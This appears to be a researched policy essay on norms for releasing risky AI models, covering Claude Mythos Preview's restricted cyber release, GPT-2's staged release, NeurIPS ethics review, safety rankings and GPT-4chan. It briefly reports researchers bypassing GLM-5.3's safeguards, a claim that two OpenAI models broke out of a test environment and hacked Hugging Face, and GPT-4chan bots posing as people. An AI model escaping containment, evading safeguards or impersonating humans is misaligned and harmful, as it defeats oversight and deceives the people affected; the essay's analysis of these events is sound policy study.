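In June, notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement, according to *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

It is less clear that finding these flaws required a restricted model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and noted that, with the project's large budget, older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI did find a large advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of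 the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This advance matters most for the case for delay, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw, while a defender mainly has to find and fix it.

The time defenders had depends on when attackers could get a similar model without effective safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) estimate that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of security skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests.

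That lag is counted back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, so an attacker had to wait less than five months after Mythos Preview for something nearly as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compares release dates, had put the gap at four to seven months for earlier open models, down from six to ten in 2025. Several months are enough to fix a lot of software if someone is available to do it, so the analyst Tom Uren went too far when he argued in June that open-weight progress had made the dispute over Mythos moot (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). But the delay could not have lasted much longer, whatever Anthropic did.

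A patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect users who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). This secrecy worked better when studying a patch took scarce experts a long time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches now seem to help attackers as well as users.

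It is harder to say whether the delay prevented much harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. A run of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months patching, so the lack of visible damage in its first weeks doesn't show what would have happened in April. A better test would compare attacks on software that the Glasswing partners had checked with attacks on similar software that they had not.

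Restriction also hindered defenders. Critics complained that it favoured large firms, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate a breach after safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. By October, Anthropic had moved to three tiers of access, which security professionals could apply for.

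Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that some expectation of restraint had spread beyond Anthropic. The company gave selected security partners early access and said it needed the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Z.ai's justification shows that it recognized a norm.

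But maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a single serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Even stronger safeguards would not have been enough, though, since Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

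## The staged release of GPT-2

Seven years before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI, then a small laboratory, also restricted a far weaker model, GPT-2, which could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first published only a much smaller version. It released the full model that November. No law required other developers to wait, so any restraint on their part was voluntary.

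### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company therefore withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset.

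The announcement was more tentative than people now remember. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

In February OpenAI promised only a public discussion in six months, not further releases. It adopted the term "staged release" in May. By then it had published a version with 124 million parameters, and it released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

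OpenAI staff spent part of this time looking for misuse on forums where people organize disinformation and harassment. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. Most of the people discussing it knew little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created much of the interest it detected. They also acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

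Outside partners showed that misuse was at least possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. It also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low for the detector to be used alone.

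In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because people could already use the smaller versions and apparently did little harm with them. Other developers had published larger models by then. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan mainly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### The reaction of other researchers

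Many researchers condemned OpenAI's caution because it broke their field's norm of sharing models. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" and said it put academics at a big disadvantage, according to a news report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, joked that the decision was "a win-win-win for OpenAI", which could exaggerate its achievement, prevent others from checking it and talk about saving the world (Packt Hub collected the tweets).

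Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, made the more serious case against withholding GPT-2. He had trained networks to write fake product reviews in 2015, and he accepted that fake text posed some risk and thought OpenAI's concern might be genuine. But he considered GPT-2 ordinary progress, the kind he would expect from any of dozens of equally strong laboratories within a month or two, so he did not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it.

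Jeremy Howard, whose own work had contributed to the methods behind such models, was less sure. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. He liked the idea of giving people time to prepare, as security researchers do. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while many people who might defend against it could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

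Lipton was probably right that many laboratories could build such a model. In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet released a full-size copy. Despite the mockery, some developers had followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the largest version of their text generator, Grover, partly because of OpenAI's argument, according to Lawfare. Hugging Face and the start-up AI21 Labs also held back larger models.

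### Two replications

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning, announced that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2. Leahy (2019) reports in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it, and that Google gave him the expensive computing time for free. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

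OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once, and three of its staff talked to him for about an hour. He found them respectful and learned a lot, but still meant to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now thought somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that developers needed shared habits of caution before then. He wanted researchers to be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their fears later proved wrong.

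His copy was also much worse than he had believed. Leahy's *Addendum* gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, as 43.79 on one standard test, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. On another test the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. He thought it wrote no better than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He gave up little by withholding it and called the decision "mostly symbolic". But he also said the failure had, if anything, tempted him to publish, since the model was no longer much of a threat. He held it back because others might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would have undercut his argument.

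This looks more like persuasion than deterrence. Nobody had threatened Leahy's standing, and an hour with the most prestigious people involved had not changed his plan. Their courtesy probably helped, though. He had expected hostility or silence, and a student who feels insulted may well publish out of spite.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had been master's students at Brown University, published their full-size copy of GPT-2 that August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again donated. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, reported results similar to the original's on most tests.

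They argued that if two students could copy the model, very many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected nobody. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, and that publishing theirs would help defenders. This second argument had some support, because Grover's developers had found that their largest model was good at recognizing its own output. OpenAI got better results from a detector built on a different kind of model, but still needed text from GPT-2 to train the detector.

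Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers, without success. They wanted technical details, not advice on whether to publish, so a reply might have changed nothing. But a reply would have given OpenAI a chance to make its case to them, as it had to Leahy. Their release meant that anyone who wanted a full-size model could get one, even though Leahy had withheld his.

### The unilateralist's curse

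*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. The action goes ahead if even one person approves, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner often overpays because the item goes to whoever valued it most.

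The effect grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of n developers has a probability p of misjudging it and going ahead. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Developers | Chance of a release if p = 2% | Chance of a release if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
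| 200 | 98% | 87% |

With 200 developers, a release is almost certain even if each has a 98 percent chance of judging it correctly. If a norm halved each developer's chance of error, the chance of a release would still be 87 percent.

According to the EA Forum's summary, the usual remedies are to talk to others before acting, decide as a group, or defer to what most of the group thinks. Leahy did the first when he announced his plan and asked for objections. But deferring to the group can also prevent good actions. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. GPT-2 is also an awkward example for them, because Gokaslan and Cohen acted alone against the wishes of the model's creators and, as far as anyone can tell, were right that it would do little harm.

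### What a delay is worth

The table shows only whether a release happens, not when, which makes restraint look almost useless in a large field. If a norm halves every developer's release rate, the expected wait for the first release doubles, however many developers there are. For example, 50 developers who each release at a steady rate of 2 percent a year average one release a year between them, so the expected wait is one year. Halving their rates raises it to two years. With 200 developers, the wait rises from three months to six.

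Some developers are more reckless than others, however. If 49 of the 50 each have a 2 percent chance of releasing in a given year, while the last is eager and averages one release a year, the expected wait is about six months. Persuading all 49 cautious developers to stop would extend the wait to about a year, as would persuading only the eager one. A campaign that wins over only people who already partly agree with it may therefore gain very little time.

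Both calculations assume that developers decide independently. A shared norm can help by removing that independence. If all 50 developers used the same test and abided by its result, either all of them would make the mistake or none would, and the chance of a release would fall from 64 percent to 2 percent.

Copying can undermine a developer's decision to withhold a model. Howard observed that the hardest step in developing a technology is often showing that it is possible, and OpenAI had done that by announcing GPT-2. Leahy and the Brown students then set out to reproduce it. Grover's code made the students' work easier, although Grover's developers had been cautious with their own largest model. Developers may also release a model because they expect somebody else to do so soon and their own release therefore seems harmless. If they all reason this way, the model comes out earlier than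 any of them would have chosen.

### Staged release after GPT-2

In 2020, OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and offered access through its own platform. Shevlane studied this change in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, along with GPT-2's staged release and the new ethics rules at AI conferences. Also in 2020, Leahy suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build a copy of GPT-3, as he recalls in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. The group that took up the idea became EleutherAI, which later published open-weight models. Leahy, whom the norm had persuaded in 2019, had therefore helped to start an organization that weakened it. He later changed course again and now campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI.

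Staging also requires a developer to keep the weights secret between steps. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that serious research into a model's effects on society generally takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

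Another weakness is that the developer chooses who gets early access, and testers may fear losing it if they report something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose instead. Anthropic still chose its own partners for Project Glasswing in 2026. By then, staged release usually meant gradually giving more people access to one model, whereas OpenAI had released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 to everyone.

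GPT-2 soon came to look harmless. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for about $20. Jack Clark had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director. By 2024 he worked at Anthropic, and he compared his earlier position to that of an investor who is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

This created a problem for later warnings. Clark had told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that the field needed examples of how to handle risky research and would have to create them. Developers can practise on a weak model at little risk and with room for mistakes. But people who hear that a model is too dangerous to release and then see it do little harm have a reason to discount the next warning. OpenAI had hedged its claims about GPT-2, but many headlines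 omitted those caveats.

Critics still use the episode in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Thickstun (2026), in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, began with GPT-2 and argued that investors hear warnings about danger as boasts about power. His column shows that people still make the charge of hype, but not how many believe it. The organizations that joined Project Glasswing that spring had evidently taken Anthropic's warning seriously. The comparison with GPT-2 also fit the July incident poorly, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it the week before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

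## Ethics rules and prestige at machine-learning conferences

Researchers mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 partly because a withheld model gives them nothing to test or build on. Norms of careful release would be easier to establish if developers were respected for being careful. NeurIPS, the leading conference in machine learning, has asked authors since 2020 to consider the harm their work might do. It could in principle enforce this because it decides which papers to accept, and most researchers badly want to publish there.

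### What the field rewards

Machine-learning researchers compete for places at a few conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and employers use acceptance there to judge candidates. Researchers also gain standing from citations, from releasing models and code that many others use, and from beating the record on a benchmark, a standard test that scores each method. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

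Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through the main sections sentence by sentence and marked every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared as a value in 96 papers, generalization (working on new data) in 89 and novelty in 77. Only 15 papers gave some justification of how the work met a need in society, and 98 didn't mention any possible harm.

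These papers all predate the NeurIPS rules, so they don't discuss harm partly because nobody had asked for it. Birhane and colleagues also didn't compare them with rarely cited papers, so the traits they found in successful papers may not be what made those papers successful. A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), covered more of computer science but left for future work whether a paper's values correlate with its citations. Testing that would help show whether authors who worry about harm are penalized for it.

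Even so, performance still counts in the field. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance draws other researchers toward the same goal and often toward larger models. Prizes also tend to reward scientific merit in a fairly narrow sense. NeurIPS (2021) chose that year's six outstanding papers for their clarity, insight, creativity and potential for lasting impact. Many researchers also have to please an employer that profits from releases. Among the papers that Birhane's group studied, 24 percent of the older ones and 55 percent of the newer ones had at least one author who worked for a company.

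### The impact statements of 2020

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. The organizers were unclear about what would happen to authors who wrote poor statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organizers promised on one official page that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned on another that reviewers might reject papers on ethical grounds.

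Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10 percent of papers in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The organizers had allowed this for very theoretical work, and a quarter of the papers on theory opted out, compared with 1 percent of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 times for synonyms of "negative". This is a crude measure, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author can describe a medical benefit without using any such word.

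Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed 300 impact statements and found that some left out negative consequences entirely, while others discussed technical limitations without explaining how these might affect people. A separate survey covered 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. Respondents described the statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it.

A few authors took these statements seriously. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won a best-paper award, so a frank account of possible harm evidently doesn't ruin a paper's chances, although the award was presumably more for the model than for the statement.

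Ashurst and colleagues reasonably think that one year, with little guidance for authors, was too short a trial to show what such statements could achieve. But better guidance would not have fixed the incentives. Authors usually lost nothing by writing two words, and describing a serious danger gave reviewers something to object to. Authors also wrote the statement at the end of a project, when they had already done the research and had strong reasons to publish it.

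### Papers rejected on ethical grounds

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in the same year. A technical reviewer who sees a possible problem can flag the paper, and people with relevant expertise then examine it. In serious cases, the conference chairs decide whether to reject the paper or accept it only if the authors make changes.

| Year | Papers examined or flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 examined | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
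| 2021 | 265 flagged in the main track | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 419 flagged in the main track, 81 in the datasets track | Ethics chairs recommended rejecting 4 datasets papers or accepting them on conditions |
| 2023 | 502 flagged in both tracks | No rejection figure published |

NeurIPS rejected four submissions on ethical grounds in 2020, or about one in 2,400, according to the conference's own account, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020). In 2021 the chairs rejected one of 9,122 main-track submissions on ethical grounds, and a datasets paper partly for ethical reasons. Ethics rejections have also been rare at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Its reviewers flagged 391 papers in 2024, and its ethics committee recommended rejecting four, according to ACL's *2024Q3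 Reports* (2024).

A strong norm can produce few rejections, because authors may avoid submitting work that they expect reviewers to condemn. Ethics review also changed some accepted papers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics reviewers sometimes asked authors to use a different dataset or restrict access to their code. The conference eventually accepted all eight papers it had placed conditions on. Some of the problems were familiar from computer security, such as describing an attack on a public system without properly warning its operator first.

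But authors could hardly predict which papers would be flagged. In 2021 the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Some reviewers flagged papers just because they disliked them. Such an unpredictable threat gives careless authors little reason to change their plans and may harm careful authors by chance.

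The chairs did not intend the review as a threat. Bengio and colleagues call it "educational, not prohibitive", and Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) also preferred guidance to penalties in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that reviewers flag, and authors can choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects people from false alarms, which are common. In 2022, 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical problem. Keeping flags private also removes most of the reputational sanction, because colleagues cannot think less of an author over a complaint they don't know about.

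Education may have worked to some extent. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 11 percent of submissions about datasets and benchmarks, down from 25 percent the year before, and its chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The drop could also mean that reviewers had become more tolerant, or less willing to create work for others. There is better evidence that the practice spread. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started similar reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason.

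### The checklist and its question about safeguards

In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative impact on society. Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements, but authors could fill that page with more results.

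*Paper Information Checklist*, a copy of the conference's instructions, states that organizers will reject papers without the checklist before review. Organizers are less strict about the answers. In 2024 the conference tested an AI assistant that examined authors' answers and suggested improvements. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) explains that only authors could use it. This avoided biasing reviewers' decisions, but it also meant that authors could ignore the assistant's advice without reviewers knowing.

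One question, headed "Safeguards", is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data "that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. These safeguards can include usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. According to the accompanying guidelines, effective safeguards are hard to provide, but authors should make a good-faith effort.

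Many papers from 2025 and 2026 answer that the question doesn't apply. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) justifies this answer only with "none of that applies to our paper". The answer is correct, since the paper compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same answer but explains that it releases only research code, tested on standard image datasets. That explanation is more informative for a reviewer, though neither paper poses the kind of danger the question is about.

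The informative cases would be papers that release powerful models, but the conference's accounts of its ethics reviews from 2021 to 2023 don't count these papers or describe their safeguards. A useful study would record which safeguards authors promised in every accepted paper that published a model's weights, then test whether those safeguards still worked on a downloaded copy. It would also have to examine papers whose authors answered "not applicable", because authors decide for themselves whether their model poses a high risk and have an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

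Stricter enforcement would affect only developers who want to publish at NeurIPS. The conference also needs the goodwill of researchers who submit papers. In March 2026 it barred submissions from organizations under certain American sanctions, including several Chinese technology companies. Senior researchers resigned in protest and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). China's main association of scientific societies said it would stop funding trips to the conference and stop counting NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. NeurIPS apologized and revised the rule within days.

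That dispute was about sanctions, and a safety rule might seem fairer to the people it affected. But NeurIPS papers are valuable only as long as universities and funders count them, so the conference can't easily impose a rule that a large part of the field rejects.

### When a show of care is informative

Even if conferences won't punish carelessness, they and others might reward care. But careless developers want the reward too. Economists have studied this problem in job markets, where employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. In Michael Spence's classic model, a degree can reveal ability even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to earn one. Similarly, a reward for care can distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if careless developers find it harder to earn.

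To put this in symbols, let B be the benefit of a reputation for care, and w the cost of producing some public evidence of it, such as a safety report. Suppose a careless developer can produce equally impressive evidence for the same w, but only by misrepresenting what it did. Outsiders discover this with probability q, and the developer then loses L. A careful developer has nothing to hide and pays only w. The evidence separates the two when

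w < B < w + qL

If B = 10, w = 1 and L = 50, outsiders have to catch more than 18 percent of careless developers to deter bluffing. If they catch only 10 percent, a careless developer expects to lose 1 + 5 = 6 and gain a reputation worth 10, so it will bluff. Everyone then publishes a report, and readers learn nothing from a report's existence.

The impact statements failed this test badly. They took almost no effort to write, and no one checked them systematically. In the 2021 experiment, the second committee flagged only 13 percent of the papers that the first had flagged, which suggests that q was low. L was probably small too, because the conference kept the flags private.

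### Candidates for a mark of status

Safety research already brings prestige. In 2025, one of the three outstanding papers at ICLR showed that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a model's answer, which makes the training easy to undo. Such a paper is good evidence of its authors' skill, but weaker evidence that their employer is careful. A careless company can pay an excellent team to publish safety papers and then ignore the team when it wants to release a product. The papers cost it no more than they would cost a careful company, and they may help it recruit.

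Hiring safety researchers has the same weakness at first, because a careless company can offer the same salaries. But researchers who have joined can see how the company makes decisions, and those who dislike what they see can leave for a competitor and perhaps explain why. A careless company therefore has to pay more to keep the same people, which is the cost difference that a signal requires. Outsiders should still interpret departures cautiously, since people also leave for money or because a project has ended. Companies can also make former employees reluctant to talk.

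Published risk reports are more promising, because a developer that has done no testing has little to report. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without one. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible and reckless, and xAI published a short report the following month. Condemnation by peers may have helped, but the company was under other pressure too. Grok had praised Hitler days before the launch, and European rules for large models were about to take effect. The report also came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

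Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Because all of these companies must report, publishing a report no longer shows which of them are careful, though the quality of the report still can if outsiders can check it. A developer with something to hide takes a much larger risk if it gives independent testers full access and lets them publish their findings without its approval. Independent testing therefore raises q in the inequality.

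The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has tried to turn such evidence into a public ranking. For its AI Safety Index, first published in December 2024, a panel of independent experts grades leading companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and openness. The panel relies on published material and a questionnaire that companies can decline to answer. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

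Grades are easy to compare, and a company with a D may be embarrassed that a rival has a C+. But the panel mostly sees documents, which a company can improve without changing how it trains or releases models. Companies may also dismiss low grades from a campaigning organization, much as militants dismiss criticism from outsiders. The poor marks for controlling advanced AI weaken the incentive further, because a company that does badly can point out that its competitors do too. For the index to be a good signal, high grades would have to depend on steps that a careless company would be reluctant to take, such as delaying a release after a failed test.

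It is also unclear whether the index has changed companies' practices much. Z.ai, for instance, rose from an F in July 2025 to a D in December, but that could reflect better practice, fuller answers to the questionnaire or different judgements by the panel. Researchers could test the index's effect by comparing companies that changed a specific practice soon after losing marks for it with companies that had the same weakness but that the institute did not grade.

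### Rewarding the appearance of safety

Critics can reasonably object that prestige rewards companies for looking safe. A company that wants a better grade will work on whatever the graders can see, and may move staff from less visible but more important work, such as monitoring how its own employees use an unreleased model. The public may then trust the company more than it should. A reputation for safety can even make a company more willing to release a risky model, if it expects the public to forgive it because of that reputation.

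Imitating responsible behavior is harmful only when it takes little effort. If a company cares only about praise, but can earn it only by letting independent testers examine each model and fixing what they find before release, its users get the same protection as they would from a sincere company. Testing then no longer shows which companies are sincere, but only because the insincere ones have started taking precautions too. Short broader-impact statements can be written without taking any precautions, so having more of them would not protect anyone.

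Those who award prizes and grades should reward precautions that are useful whatever the motive behind them, and should prefer precautions that others can verify. For example, they might reward a laboratory for postponing a launch after outside testers found a problem. Such rewards would have to be large, because a week of good publicity would hardly make up for the users lost to a competitor.

This approach also requires developers to have a reputation to protect. If testers catch a well-known company in a lie, its customers and staff will remember. Someone who publishes models under a pseudonym can switch to another name, so L is close to zero for them.

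## Condemned and uncensored models on Hugging Face

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who had a reputation to protect, released a model he had trained on one of the most hateful forums on the internet, and hundreds of researchers publicly condemned him for it. This is probably the clearest case of AI researchers shaming a named person over a release. By 2026 thousands of models without safeguards were available on Hugging Face, many of them from anonymous developers.

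### GPT-4chan

Kilcher has a doctorate in machine learning and explains research papers on YouTube. He started with GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy co-founded. He fine-tuned it on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, where many users write racist, antisemitic and misogynistic abuse. The dataset held 134.5 million posts, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022). Kilcher then ran bots on the same board, where they posed as people. In one day they wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts, according to The Next Web, and they wrote over 30,000 before he stopped them.

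On 3 June he published a video about the experiment, in which he called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet", and put the trained model on Hugging Face. He had contacted the company beforehand. It was working on a way to make users request access to a model or accept conditions first, but he went ahead before the feature was ready. After researchers complained, Hugging Face rushed the feature out, restricted access and soon disabled the model. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reports that people had downloaded it over 1,400 times by then, and that several people had posted copies elsewhere.

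Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that nobody had shown actual harm, that people could do the same with models that were already public, and that he had kept the bots' code to himself. The first argument is weak because the model had only just been released. The second is better, since GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were both available to anyone, but he had saved others the work of combining them. He also noted that GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-3 on a standard test of truthfulness. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, replied that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of that test.

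On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Kurenkov, and Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, who had helped compile the dataset Kilcher used. Liang and Reich accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. They objected to letting the model post hateful comments while posing as a person, and a rule against that is narrow and easy to follow. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but said that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" (Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*).

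### What the condemnation cost Kilcher

Hugging Face had disabled the model before the statement appeared, so the statement could affect only Kilcher's standing and other people's plans. There is little sign that his standing suffered for long. Within months he was helping to lead Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. It drew more than 13,500 volunteers, and in 2023 NeurIPS accepted a paper about its dataset, with Kilcher as a lead author. He also remained chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss company he had co-founded to sell search software to law firms, which raised more than $10 million in 2024. The AI Incident Database's *Yannic Kilcher* page still lists him as the developer and deployer of GPT-4chan, but this does not seem to have deterred volunteers or investors. He may have lost invitations or friendships without any public record of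 it.

Kilcher's own audience mostly liked the video. It soon had 143,000 views, making it his fifth most watched, although he earned no advertising money from it. Messages on his public chat server, which Kurenkov read, show that Kilcher had more or less expected AI ethics researchers to be angry. A few days after the release, he tweeted that they were "just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to an old internet prank. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the University of Adelaide researcher who had first raised the alarm, received transphobic and other hateful messages. Kilcher condemned the messages, but anyone thinking of criticizing the next such release could see that they might receive similar abuse.

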